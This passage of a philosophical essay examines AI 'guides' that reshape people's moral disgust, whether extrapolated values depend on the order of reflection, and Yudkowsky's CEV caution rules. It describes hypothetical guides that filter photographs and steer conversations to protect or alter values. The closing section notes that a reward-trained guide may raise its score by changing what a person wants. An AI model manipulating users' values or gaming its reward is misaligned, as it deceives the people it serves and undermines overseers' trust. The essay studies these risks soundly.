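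This assumes that she hears the true history. Christman's 2009 version of the condition, which Quante quotes in full, requires that the history be "adequately described". But the guide may be the only one with a complete record of the sessions. It could tell her that they had explored the subject together for six weeks, at her own pace. Or it could tell her that it had shown her 400 photographs, noticed that each batch made her calmer, and dropped two interviews that had made her doubtful. Both accounts could be true, but she might accept her new view after hearing the first and reject it after the second.

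She would probably find the flattering account easier to believe. Christman reviews evidence that people often misidentify their own motives and resist information that doesn't fit their picture of themselves. He says his test doesn't require accurate self-knowledge, because it depends on how things look from the person's own point of view. That may be reasonable in politics, his subject, when a citizen speaks for her own values. Relying on a person's point of view is risky when the guide has shaped both her values and her understanding of how she came to hold them. She would need an account from someone else that includes what the guide considered showing her but left out.

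Even a full account may come too late to reverse the change. Christman says an autonomous person must also be able to change the traits she rejects, unlike an unwilling addict who understands his craving perfectly and can't escape it. If the guard were horrified by what his wife tells him, his horror would show that something had gone wrong, but he might still be unable to feel sick at a beating.

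### Keeping a disgust one would have outgrown

A guide that asks for approval at every stage may avoid changing people who don't want to change, but it can still prevent a legitimate change, which Ammann points out is a failure too. For example, an old man who is revolted by his granddaughter's marriage to a man of another race might tell his AI guide to protect his values. The guide then filters out the wedding photographs, suggests other plans on the days of family dinners, and changes the subject when he wonders aloud what the husband is like. Without the guide, he would have gone to a few dinners, found that he liked the husband, and been ashamed of his revulsion within a year.

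He approved of the guide's methods at the start and is content with the result. If someone showed him the full record, he would thank the guide. The guide has his approval at all three points, yet it has still wronged him by keeping him from people and facts that would have given him good reason to change. (It has wronged the couple too.)

Ammann argues that blocking legitimate change in this way can violate a person's freedom to shape his own life. She draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought people should protect their ability to change their minds because they have so often been wrong about morality. She also describes how a system could block such change without anyone intending it. Once a guide has recorded a value in explicit terms, such as "dislikes mixed marriages", it may use that record to direct the person's attention and screen out whatever would have shown him that the record was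 incomplete or mistaken. He becomes less likely to discover the error as the guide gets better at serving the recorded value.

The guide could have let the old man see the invitations and answered his question about the husband. Someone may object that this would be paternalistic because it ignores what he told the guide he wanted, but he would still be entitled to stay at home. The case for showing him the invitations and answering his question would be even stronger if he had said he wanted to find out whether he was wrong.

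The guard would also have lost his revulsion if left alone, but only because his job would have worn it away, not because he would have outgrown it. A guide that helped him resist this would not have blocked a legitimate change. Both men might have been glad afterwards, so to tell them apart we have to look at what would have changed them.

### Combining the three approvals

Approval counts for more when the process has influenced it less. The water drinker's approval can come close to the best kind. She asked to lose her disgust before the sessions began, is still pleased after a month without the guide, and doesn't change her mind when someone else shows her the complete record, so she seems to have no remaining grounds for complaint.

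The woman who now accepts cloning could approve of her change of view in the same three ways. Her approval would be good evidence that the guide had not worked against her will, but it would not show what had changed her mind.

If she objected at any of the three points, the guide would need to answer her objection, even if she kept her new view. Her objection wouldn't settle whether the change was legitimate either, because people sometimes resent having their mistakes corrected. But an objection made before the sessions have dulled a feeling deserves particular attention, because she can still feel what she stands to lose.

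## Does dependence on order show that an extrapolation has no unique answer?

The woman might have approved just as firmly of the opposite result if the guide had presented the same material in another order, even if she approved of the six weeks beforehand, afterward and on reading the full record. An AI system designed to act on what she would value after reflection would then have two answers to choose from.

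If that can happen, there may be no single set of values that a person would have after idealization. The argument for this has four steps. In it, an intervention is any single thing the guide does, such as stating a fact, making an argument or showing a photograph.

1. An idealization lists the interventions a person should go through, but not their order.
2. Different orders would lead the same person to different values, and in each case those values would be stable.
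3. No order is better than the others unless we add a further value judgment.
4. Therefore, the idealization does not determine a single set of values.

Values are stable in this sense if more reflection wouldn't change them. Without that condition, the argument would treat even a temporary effect of order as proof that an extrapolation has no unique answer. When the woman read two reports about cloning, for instance, their order affected her confidence only until she had read both.

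In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith suggests that a person could eventually learn every fact, read every novel and have every experience, and still end up with very different values depending on what came first. He supports this with an everyday example of a man who meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, and then moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met someone else, he might never have read Seneca. The example shows that people's values depend on which experiences they have, but not that the same experiences in another order would have produced different values.

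An idealizer could try to avoid the first premise by specifying only the end state of reflection, for example by defining a person's idealized values as those of a version of her who knows everything. Carlsmith doubts that this would pick out a single version. If facts alone can't determine what anyone should want for its own sake, as Hume thought, then complete knowledge may leave a person's inner conflicts unresolved. A woman torn between sympathy for infertile couples and unease at choosing a child's genes could know everything about cloning and still be torn. Two equally informed versions of her might settle the conflict differently.

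### When do different routes meet again?

We can make the second premise more precise by treating each intervention as a function. It takes the woman's whole state of mind before the intervention, including her beliefs, feelings and verdicts, to her state of mind afterwards. If *f* and *g* are two interventions, doing *f* first and *g* second takes her from an initial state *s* to *g*(*f*(*s*)).

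Two interventions *f* and *g* commute if *g*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*g*(*s*)) for every state *s*. Learning two unrelated facts commutes for someone with a perfect memory, because she ends up knowing both in either order. Putting on a sock and putting on a shoe do not commute. If every pair of interventions on a list commutes, the order can't matter, because we can turn any order into any other by swapping adjacent interventions.

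An extrapolation can have a single answer even if its interventions don't commute, as long as the routes meet again later. A process is confluent if, after any two routes from the same start, further steps can bring the person to a common state. To check this directly, we would have to compare every route with every other, but in 1942 the mathematician Max Newman proved a result that makes the task easier. It uses two conditions:

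- A process terminates if it can't go on changing the person's state for ever.
- A process is locally confluent if routes can meet again after any single fork. In other words, if one intervention would take her from *s* to *t* and another would take her from *s* to *u*, then further steps can lead from both *t* and *u* to a common state.

By Newman's lemma, a process that terminates and is locally confluent is also confluent, meaning that further interventions can bring together any two states reached from the same starting point. Each starting point therefore has exactly one end state, which no further intervention changes, because two different end states could not be brought together.

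Local confluence alone doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Suppose someone keeps wavering about cloning. When she leans toward accepting it, she may settle on accepting it or swing to leaning against it. When she leans against it, she may settle on rejecting it or swing back. The routes can meet again after any single fork. For example, if she could have settled on accepting cloning but swung the other way, she can still swing back and accept it. But she may end up settled on either view. The lemma doesn't apply because she could waver forever.

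### Exposure and one argument

Suppose we measure disgust at cloning on a scale from 0 to 1. The woman starts at 0.8, with the verdict "wrong". Each exposure halves her disgust but doesn't affect her verdict. She also hears one argument in favour of cloning, which she accepts only if her disgust is below 0.5. Her verdict changes to "acceptable" if she accepts the argument and stays "wrong" if she rejects it.

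| Order | Start | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, then argument | 0.8, wrong | 0.4, wrong | 0.4, acceptable |
| Argument, then exposure | 0.8, wrong | 0.8, wrong | 0.4, wrong |

Both orders use the same two interventions and leave her disgust at 0.4, but they lead her to opposite verdicts, so the interventions don't commute.

The difference disappears if she hears the argument again. In the second row, her disgust is now low enough for her to accept the argument, so she ends at 0.4 and "acceptable", as in the first row.

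Newman's lemma shows that this holds for longer routes too, if we assume that exposure has no effect once her disgust reaches 0.1. Exposure can then lower her disgust at most three times (to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1), and her verdict can change only once, so the process ends after at most four changes. Routes can fork only when her disgust is 0.4 or 0.2 and her verdict is still "wrong", because either another exposure or the argument would then change her state. Whichever comes first, doing the other next leads to the same state. Every route that continues until nothing more can change therefore ends at 0.1 and "acceptable".

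Now suppose that rejections are permanent, perhaps because she has told her sister that the argument is nonsense and doesn't want to take it back. If she hears the argument before any exposure, she rejects it and ends at 0.1 and "wrong". If she has an exposure first, she can still end at 0.1 and "acceptable". The process still terminates, but it is no longer locally confluent, because the two routes from her starting point can never meet.

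### Agreement without good reasons

A guide could also produce agreement by repeating the exposure before presenting the argument. After *n* exposures, disgust that began at *d* falls to *d*/2ⁿ, so two exposures bring even the highest possible disgust, 1, down to 0.25. Everyone would then accept the argument on first hearing it, so it wouldn't matter whether rejections stick.

The same rules would work on the prison guard. If his disgust at beatings also starts at 0.8, and the argument is that regular beatings keep the prison quiet, then after two evenings of footage his disgust is at 0.2 and he accepts the argument. A guide with unlimited footage could bring every guard to this view, whatever order it showed the films in. The extrapolation would then have a unique answer, which is that the beatings are acceptable.

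This happens because, in the example, whether people accept an argument depends on their disgust, not on how good the argument is. We could add a rule that people accept only sound arguments. Exposure might then help the woman consider a sound argument about cloning without changing the guard's verdict. But we would need some other way to tell which arguments are sound, since agreement between routes doesn't show it.

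Carlsmith imagines a more exotic case where one idea takes over every version of a person on the way to full information, whatever they do to avoid it. All the routes would converge on that idea, but the idea could still seem wrong. He is unsure whether idealizing subjectivism can distinguish such a trap from the truth about what the person should value.

Removing obstacles to agreement isn't always good, either. Suppose the guard hears the case for beatings while they still revolt him, rejects it, and refuses to hear it again. That refusal protects him from the effects of the footage. A designer who let everyone revisit every rejected argument would get more agreement, but would take that protection away.

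The single answer in the example also depends on the assumption that disgust only falls, whereas real disgust can recover after a break. Suppose a month away from the guide restores the woman's disgust to 0.8, and she accepts a certain argument against cloning only when her disgust is above 0.5. She could then accept cloning after every round of exposure and reject it after every break. The process would be confluent, because she could get from any state to any other, but it would have no end state, so her answer would depend on when someone asked her.

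### Advisers who live every life

Full-information theories, such as Railton's, need an adviser who knows what different lives are like, and she may have to live them to find out. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, considers two ways she could do this.

In the serial model, she lives one life after another and remembers them all, so her earlier lives affect how she experiences the later ones. If she spent her first life as a surgeon, she might not be able to learn in her second what surgery is like for someone who faints at the sight of blood. After living in ten cities, she couldn't learn what it is like to know only one village. The order of her lives would therefore affect what she learned from them.

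In the amnesia model, she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all her memories at the end. This lets her begin every life fresh, but she might judge the surgeon's life best while she is the surgeon, and the villager's life best while she is the villager. When her memories return, she has to reconcile these judgments, and the amnesia gives her no method for doing so.

We can apply the amnesia model to the worked example by resetting the woman's disgust to 0.8 before each intervention. The exposure lowers it to 0.4, but she still thinks cloning is wrong. After the reset to 0.8, she hears the argument and rejects it. She judges cloning wrong both times, whichever intervention comes first. Amnesia makes the order irrelevant, as hearing the argument again did, but it produces the opposite verdict, so someone would still have to choose between the two procedures.

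The philosopher Connie Rosati raises a related problem about the adviser's point of view. What a person notices and cares about in a life depends on her character, and living very different lives would change her character, so it is unclear who the fully informed adviser would be. If her character came from whichever life affected her most, her advice might depend on the order in which she had lived the lives. If we gave her a fixed character instead, our choice would already favour some lives over others.

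Defenders of full information can reply that an adviser doesn't have to share a reaction to understand it. A doctor can know that a drug would make a patient crave more of it without craving it herself. Similarly, the guard's adviser could know that the footage would leave the guard calm, and judge that prospect by the guard's present values. This would avoid the effects of watching the footage. But it also gives those values priority, which they wouldn't deserve if they were confused, so it works best after someone has corrected the guard's factual mistakes.

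Another reply is that Sobel sets too high a standard. Wine tasters know that a sweet wine can make the next one taste sour, yet they still produce useful rankings by rinsing their mouths, tasting again and varying the order. An adviser who made occasional mistakes could likewise be much more reliable than the person she advises. This is a good defence of asking for advice, but it helps idealizing subjectivists less. They think the adviser's attitudes determine what is valuable for the person, so on their view there is no independent ranking of lives for the adviser to get approximately right.

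### Computer models of reflective equilibrium

Philosophers often revise their moral views by reflective equilibrium. They begin with judgments about particular cases, look for principles that explain them, and adjust both until they fit together. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns this method into a computer model, which lets us see whether such adjustment has a single result.

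The model represents a subject as a small set of sentences, some of which imply or contradict others. An agent starts with commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and looks for a theory made up of a few principles. A formula scores each combination of commitments and theory on three things: how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how much it explains relative to the number of principles it uses, and how faithful the commitments are to those she started with. The agent chooses the theory with the best score, then the commitments with the best score given that theory, and repeats these steps until neither changes.

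*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) illustrates this with an agent who starts with three judgments. Two are the usual verdicts on the trolley problem, that a bystander may flip the switch but must not push the man. The third is that a judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages from rioters. One possible principle is that a person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. It explains the judgments about pushing and about the judge but contradicts the one about the switch. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the agent adopts the principle and decides that flipping the switch is wrong. Freivogel notes that she could resolve the conflict in other ways, for instance by adopting a different theory.

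Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops, because there are only finitely many combinations and an adjustment never lowers the score. But it doesn't always reach the same result. In one of their examples, an agent starts with five commitments and can choose between two incompatible principles. Each principle explains three of the commitments and contradicts a fourth, so they do equally well. The program breaks the tie at random, so the agent can end up with either principle. In Newman's terms, the process terminates but isn't locally confluent.

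Freivogel tested how often this happens by running the model from 26,000 starting points, with seven sentences and randomly generated arguments. In 13,621 runs, the agent could reach at least one full equilibrium, where the score is as high as possible and the theory accounts for all of her commitments and nothing else. She had exactly one in 10,440 of those runs (77%). Agents who started with different commitments on the same subject agreed much less often. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each agent had exactly one full equilibrium, only 648 (27%) had the same one.

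The 77% does not measure the share of people for whom order makes no difference, because the model's agent never considers her options in order. At each step, she compares every possible theory or every possible set of commitments at once, and path dependence arises only from ties. Freivogel mentions that Daniel Bonevac and Tristram McPherson argue that the order of adjustments can affect the result of reflective equilibrium, but this model can't test their claim. It does show that an agent without order effects can still lack a unique answer.

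The range of answers was usually limited. In a second set of simulations, Freivogel took 30 subjects and tried every possible set of initial commitments, 2,186 for each subject. In the median subject, 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different ones. Across all starting points, the equilibria in every subject disagreed about every sentence. But from any one starting point, such complete disagreement occurred in only 8 of 30,879 cases. If people are anything like these agents, one person's reflection may be able to justify several results, but not every result.

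It is uncertain how closely the model resembles real inquiry. A realistic inquiry can easily involve more than a hundred sentences, and Freivogel expects more sentences to produce more ties. But the model ignores that people hold some convictions more strongly than others, which would break many ties. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) compares four versions of the model, but the results depended so heavily on details such as the number of sentences and the weights that they supported no general conclusions about how well the versions perform.

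The weights also matter for the third premise, because someone has to choose them. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method requires particular weights, whether the weights depend on the subject, or whether each agent may set her own. Carlsmith discusses the suggestion that we copy the standards that work in subjects with right answers. If simple theories tend to be true in physics, perhaps simplicity should count in ethics too. He asks why it should, if there is no independent truth about value for simple theories to describe.

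Agreement between people also matters for CEV, which looks for wishes that humanity shares. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a model in which every agent is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. They found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to converge on a small number of equilibria, even with many constraints on how the agents deliberate. So even if each person's extrapolation had a single answer, the answers might still differ from person to person.

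### Would order matter to an idealized person?

The trolley experiments only weakly support the second premise, because their reliable results concern people who were still working through the stories. But an idealized person could go back over everything as often as she liked.

Some of the likely causes of those order effects would then disappear. Anchoring is a bias, and idealizations usually remove biases. A person might approve of flipping the switch and then learn from the pushing case that her rule was faulty. She could then reconsider the switch with the same counterexample in mind as someone who had read the cases in the opposite order.

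A desire for consistency might survive idealization. If an idealized person is surer that pushing is wrong than that flipping the switch is acceptable, she will change her mind about the switch whichever case she considers first. If she is equally sure of both, she may keep whichever verdict she reached first, and rereading the stories need not give her a reason to change it. So we should expect order to matter mainly when her reasons are closely balanced.

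Greater intelligence might make the problem worse. Schwitzgebel suspected that philosophers are especially good at finding principles to defend verdicts they have already reached. An idealized person could be even better at this, and could answer every later objection to whatever she happened to conclude first. To avoid this, she would have to be willing to give up a position she could still defend.

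The cause most specific to disgust is that a person can revisit a photograph without recovering her first reaction to it. The woman could partly solve this by writing down on the first evening how strongly cloning revolted her. But after six weeks of exposure, she might take the note less seriously because she could no longer feel what it described. She would more easily remember that she had been disgusted than why the disgust had seemed important.

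Nobody can test an idealized person, but researchers could have groups who read the same cases in different orders review them all several times. If the groups moved closer together with each review and eventually agreed, that would be evidence against the second premise, but it would be evidence for the premise if the difference stopped shrinking before they agreed. People who expect a single answer have no such evidence either. Carlsmith describes convergence as something an idealizer can hope for.

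### Is any order the right one?

The third premise is too strong, because some orders are better for reasons that don't depend on anyone's moral views. A person should learn what cloning is before she hears arguments about it. A guide that waited until the last evening to correct the woman's false picture would have wasted most of the six weeks.

This rules out many orders but leaves many others. Ten interventions have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. If five of them are basic facts that must come before the other five, 5! × 5! = 14,400 orders remain. It is not obvious how we could use understanding to choose among these.

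A guide could choose one of the remaining orders at random. That would stop it from picking the order that led to the answer it wanted, but the woman's answer might then depend on the draw. It could also follow the order in which she would have come across the material by herself, but that order depends on accidents such as having a sister who is a fertility doctor. It could put everything on one page, which works for short facts and arguments. But exposure takes time, so the guide would still have to decide whether she read the page before or after the exposure.

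People who disagree about disgust will probably disagree about the order too. Someone who thinks the woman's revulsion distorts her judgment will want it to fade before she hears the argument, so that she can consider the argument fairly. Someone who thinks revulsion can be a sign of wrongdoing will want her to hear the argument while she still feels revulsion. In the worked example, if each intervention happens only once, she accepts cloning under the first order and rejects it under the second. Here the third premise does seem right, because choosing the order means taking a side in the dispute about disgust.

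The same argument may fail for other questions. The reluctant water drinker already sees nothing wrong with drinking the water, so the order of her exposures could change how long she takes to lose her disgust without changing her verdict. If we count the guard's revulsion as a response to cruelty, we have a reason to exclude the hours of deadening footage, and the remaining routes might all leave him opposed to the beatings. An extrapolation could therefore have a single answer about recycled water and about beatings, but more than one about cloning.

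## What should an extrapolation do when different orders give different answers?

If different orders would leave the woman with different views of cloning, an AI system acting on her behalf needs a rule for what to do about cloning. Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of problem when he proposed CEV, and he mostly wanted the system to hold back.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky described three ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable. He called his terms for them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

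Spread is his word for unpredictability. It can arise because the result is random, depends on unknown facts, or would take too much computing to work out. For example, someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. If the woman would accept cloning after 60 of every 100 possible orders, her view of cloning has a large spread.

Muddle means self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. A nurse who is disgusted by washing patients might long to be rid of the disgust, then fear she has become callous once it has gone and want it back. A guide can't find out which state she prefers by learning more about her, because she always prefers the one she isn't in.

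Distance measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. The water drinker would readily agree that she'd be better off without her disgust, so the distance is short. The distance is medium for the old man revolted by his granddaughter's marriage, who might need a year of family dinners before his mistake seemed obvious. The distance is long when the wish makes no sense to the present person. For example, a vastly more intelligent version of the old man might be disgusted by wedding photographs for reasons nobody alive could follow.

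This scale doesn't work well for the prison guard. He understands what it would be like not to mind beatings, and the prospect appals him. Measuring how hard a wish is to explain does little to detect a bad change that is easy to understand. Requiring firm steps might help, since watching hours of footage is hardly a firm step toward approving of beatings, but Yudkowsky didn't define a firm step.

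### Yudkowsky's rules of caution

Under Yudkowsky's rules, a system needs more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Distance and spread should weaken the case for doing something much faster than the case for preventing something. Suppose people's distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can grasp today. He thought this might not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but was probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

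A system should also leave options open where it can't predict what people will decide. Yudkowsky later applied this principle to extrapolations with several stable end points. He wrote that the AI should keep good-enough routes to those end points open and "not try to decide itself".

If there is too much spread and muddle, the system must not guess. It can set the question aside and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. Yudkowsky was willing to let it first try a different "order of evaluation", meaning the order in which the system takes up its own questions, not the order in which a person encounters facts and arguments. He allowed only two such orders, presumably because a system that tried every order could pick whichever gave a tidy answer. If the second order also fails, the system should stop, because "it looks like humankind doesn't want anything".

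The 2004 proposal can work without a unique answer. Yudkowsky wrote that the system extrapolates a range of possibilities, and that there may be no definite answer even in principle. He also considered that different starting designs might lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard, and responded "okay. Whatever", as long as people end up somewhere good to live.

A related theory about the meaning of "right" is more vulnerable to order effects. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, identifies what is right for a person at a given moment with the result of running the extrapolation on that person, which it treats as a fixed "logical constant". The entry compares this to the number of apples on a table, which doesn't change when someone miscounts them. If two orders of the same material give different results, it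 is unclear which one "right" refers to. A defender could answer that it refers to the whole range of results, but then "Is cloning right?" would have no yes-or-no answer for the woman.

### An invented tally

We can compare the possible rules by imagining a system that simulates each of the three people going through the same material in 100 different orders. The numbers are invented.

- **Recycled water:** 98 orders end without the revulsion. The other two finish with a film of raw sewage entering the plant. The woman thinks the water is fine to drink in all 100.
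- **Cloning:** 60 orders end without the revulsion and with the verdict "acceptable". The other 40 end with the revulsion and the verdict "wrong".
- **Beatings:** The material includes the hundreds of hours of footage. 90 orders leave the guard without his revulsion and willing to accept beatings. In the other ten, long breaks between films let the revulsion recover, and he still condemns them.

The system has to decide whether to help the water drinker lose her disgust, and whether to count the other two people as for or against cloning and beatings when it acts on their behalf.

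| Rule | Recycled water (98 of 100 lose the revulsion) | Cloning (60 of 100) | Beatings (90 of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act only if all orders agree | Do nothing about her disgust | Count her on neither side | Count him on neither side |
| Follow the majority of orders | Help her lose it | Count her in favour | Count him in favour |
| Use the order the person would choose | Help her lose it | Probably count her against | Count him against |
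| Keep the present reaction until all orders agree | Leave her disgust in place | Count her against | Count him against |
| Accept that there are several answers | Let her decide | Let her decide | Let him decide |

Following the answer that most orders give helps the water drinker but counts the guard as a supporter of beatings. Keeping each person's present reaction preserves the guard's opposition to beatings but leaves the water drinker with a disgust she wants to lose. Letting people choose the order seems to work in both cases, but only because these two people would choose sensibly.

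### When all the orders agree

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of CEV, recommends that when people disagree, an AI should act only on the wishes they share. If people agree in not wanting to be destroyed by an AI that makes paperclips, but want different pizza toppings, a good AI should prevent the destruction and not intervene in the choice of toppings.

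The question of cloning is harder to leave undecided than the question of pizza, because a country either permits cloning clinics or doesn't. Waiting keeps both options open for the country, but some infertile couples will be too old by the time it decides. Counting the guard on neither side deprives the prisoners of a supporter.

Full agreement also becomes rarer as the system checks more orders. If each order independently has a 1% chance of giving an odd result, the chance that none does is

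0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 for 100 orders, and 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004 for 1,000 orders.

A designer would probably have to settle for less than full agreement, such as 95%. The system could then help the water drinker. But another hundred hours of footage might raise the number of orders in which the guard favours beatings from 90 to 95 or 100. The system would then count him in favour of beatings, even though the higher agreement would reflect only how much footage he had watched.

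The claims they agree on may also be too weak to be useful. For example, all 100 versions of the woman might agree that cloned children shouldn't suffer, but supporters and opponents of cloning already believe that.

Repeatedly adjusting the extrapolation until the orders agree on more is risky. Arbital says that if nothing coheres anywhere, the designers probably chose a poor definition and should rethink it. But it warns against making a dozen attempts, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

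### Counting the orders

To follow the majority, the system needs a weight for each order. Equal weights aren't neutral, because the result then depends on how someone divides up the material. With one film and one argument, half of the possible orders start with the film. If an editor cuts the film into ten clips, about 91% of the orders start with a clip. Suppose the woman accepts cloning whenever she sees some of the film before hearing the argument. The editor has then turned an even split into a large majority for cloning without adding any material.

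Counting works better for predicting what a population would think. If each of 10,000 people independently has a 60% chance of accepting cloning, the number who accept it will almost always fall between 5,850 and 6,150. The split is predictable, even though the population doesn't agree. Yudkowsky similarly hoped that a system that couldn't predict any one person's view might still predict that about 80% of humanity would agree on something. The prediction fails if people's answers aren't independent, as when one guide takes everybody through the same order.

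A more elaborate method lets different versions of a person bargain. It is based on a 2009 proposal by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. They imagine a parliament in which delegates represent each theory, with more delegates for more probable theories. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* calls the model under-specified. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* adapts the model to a single person. It simulates versions of her that start at different times and develop along different paths, then has some of them vote and trade with one another.

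Trading takes into account how strongly each version cares. The ten versions of the guard who still condemn beatings might give up almost anything to stop them, while the other ninety may hardly care whether they continue. The ten could then win despite being outnumbered. Arbital expects something similar with cruelty to animals, where a few people who strongly oppose it should prevail over a majority who gain little from it. But trading also helps anyone with a strong disgust, even if it is a prejudice.

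The outcome of bargaining depends on what happens if the delegates can't agree. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection by Thomas Cederborg to a version in which a randomly chosen delegate would then become dictator. Suppose 1% of the delegates want to create a hell that is 100 times as bad for the others as getting their own way would be good. For one of the others, the random choice is worth

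0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

That is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 1% could demand nearly everything in return for their cooperation.

Voting can also make the answer depend on order again, which is the problem it was supposed to solve. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, considers how to combine the moral preferences of idealized advisers who may still disagree, a question that theorists of collective choice have explored little. Suppose the woman's versions are choosing between banning cloning, allowing it only for infertile couples, and allowing it for everyone. A third of them rank the policies in that order. Another third most want to help infertile couples, and would rather allow cloning for everyone than ban it. The rest want the same rule for everybody, preferably permission but otherwise a ban. Two thirds then prefer a ban to the infertile-only policy,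 two thirds prefer the infertile-only policy to general permission, and two thirds prefer general permission to a ban. If they vote on two policies at a time and drop the loser, any of the three can win, depending on which two they vote on first.

### Choosing one order

The system could avoid combining answers by using only one order, but that gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the order. Yudkowsky suggested that programmers who dislike the outcome of one design should get about three tries, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future. A choice between two equal options is one bit, so a choice among three is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. Someone who could foresee the results of all 3,628,800 orders of ten interventions, and choose freely among them, would have almost 22 bits.

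The person whose values are being extrapolated is the natural one to choose the order, as CEV's clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" suggests. The guard would choose one of the ten orders that leave his opposition to beatings intact. The woman might ask to hear the arguments while cloning still revolts her, which makes her more likely to end up opposed. But the choice depends on the values the chooser already has. The guard who was ashamed of his revulsion would pick one of the other ninety orders, and the old man would pick whichever order delayed the family dinners longest.

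Yudkowsky suggests a way to reduce this dependence on present values when he discusses what counts as wisdom. Someone can ask what definition of wisdom she would choose if she knew more, then ask her wiser self the same question, and repeat this until the answer stops changing. The woman could use the same method to choose an order. But people tend to approve of whatever process changed them, so she might keep recommending the order she chose at the start, whether that put the arguments or the photographs first. Her answer would then be stable but still depend on her initial choice.

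### Keeping the present reaction

A system could instead treat people's present reactions as correct until every order leads to the same different reaction. This rule is simple, and it makes it harder for a guide to gain by choosing the order of the material. But the woman's present revulsion also results from an order, the one in which she happened to come across films, sermons and news reports about cloning. The rule gives this accidental order priority over the 100 the system simulated.

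It also favours the status quo. Yudkowsky asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. A system that kept their reactions until every order gave the same answer might have kept them for a very long time.

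Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" to check what such a system would do before people switch it on. The judge would look at the expected outcome and say only yes or no. The judge would need to be unusually tolerant, because Yudkowsky is certain that something in even a very good future would horrify people today.

### Living with several answers

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith suggests that people may have to tolerate indeterminacy, even a great deal of it. For example, some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how much hair makes someone not bald. A person's possible idealized selves may also agree on enough to be useful. Few of Carlsmith's idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can call either one a mistake without knowing which self to follow.

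This is reassuring when all the disputed answers are tolerable. Thoughtful people hold both views of cloning, so the woman might accept that either would be reasonable for her to reach. But ninety of the guard's possible selves accept beatings, and he has no reason to tolerate that.

Carlsmith answers that people aren't obliged to obey their idealized selves. When a friend was distressed that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self and the process that produced it. The guard can likewise take the tally as a warning and refuse the footage. On this view, the possible selves are advisers, and the person has to decide which to trust.

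Yudkowsky was wary of such advisers. He guessed that a system that argued with humanity, or even displayed its reasoning, would do harm, because people should work out their own philosophies. If the woman learned that 60 of 100 orders would leave her at ease with cloning, she might stop thinking about it and accept the majority result. But without that information, she couldn't protect herself as the guard could.

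Leaving the decision to the person also gives up much of what idealization was meant to provide. The woman would choose with her present fears and mistakes, although she would at least know that the choice was open. Arbital describes a compromise for someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could work out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer varied wildly with how the helper explained the problem, the helper could do something simpler, such as letting them choose and making sure the pizza isn't poisoned. For the woman, the simpler help would be an accurate account of what cloning involves.

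### When "no" counts for more than "yes"

Disgust usually tells people not to do something, so a system that listens more readily to "no" will tend to protect it. We can see how much by giving extra weight to the orders in which a revulsion survives. It prevails if

weight × (orders that keep it) > orders that remove it.

Protecting the guard's revulsion requires a weight above 90/10 = 9. The threshold is 60/40 = 1.5 for the woman's revulsion at cloning and 98/2 = 49 for the water drinker's revulsion. A weight of 20 would therefore protect the guard's revulsion while letting the system help the water drinker, which most people would welcome. But it would also count the woman firmly against cloning, although most orders led her to accept it.

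The extra caution makes sense for the guard because his revulsion might never come back once lost, and he loses nothing worthwhile by keeping it. The same caution is a fault when a revulsion is mistaken and harms other people. Suppose that 85 of 100 orders would remove the old man's disgust at his granddaughter's marriage. His disgust still prevails if each order that keeps it counts more than 85/15, or about 5.7, times as much as an order that removes it. Every weight that protects the guard's revulsion therefore also protects the old man's prejudice. The system can't tell the two apart by counting orders and would need information about what each revulsion responds to.

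The rule can also work against a revulsion, depending on which outcome the system treats as the one to prevent. In Yudkowsky's account, the most important "no" comes from future selves who warn people that they will regret something. The old man's future selves might warn him not to miss the wedding, which would count against his disgust. With cloning, a future self could regret either having allowed it or having stopped a couple from using it. Yudkowsky required less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than a broad one, so stopping one dangerous clinic would be easier to justify than banning cloning for ever.

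He had second thoughts about these rules in the same paper. They created too much inertia, he wrote, because people who must compromise on everything can hardly ever agree to stop compromising. So he no longer required the rules about how much agreement the system needs, and allowed them into its initial design only if they wouldn't make it too hard to change. He kept the rule that a system must never force an answer where it can't find one.

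## Can an AI guide be built and tested to these standards?

Yudkowsky's rules specify when a system should hold back, but developers mostly shape an AI system's behaviour by training it to raise a score, called a reward, that is meant to reflect what people want. A guide that can change what a person wants may raise its score by doing so instead of by helping her.

### Whose preferences count?

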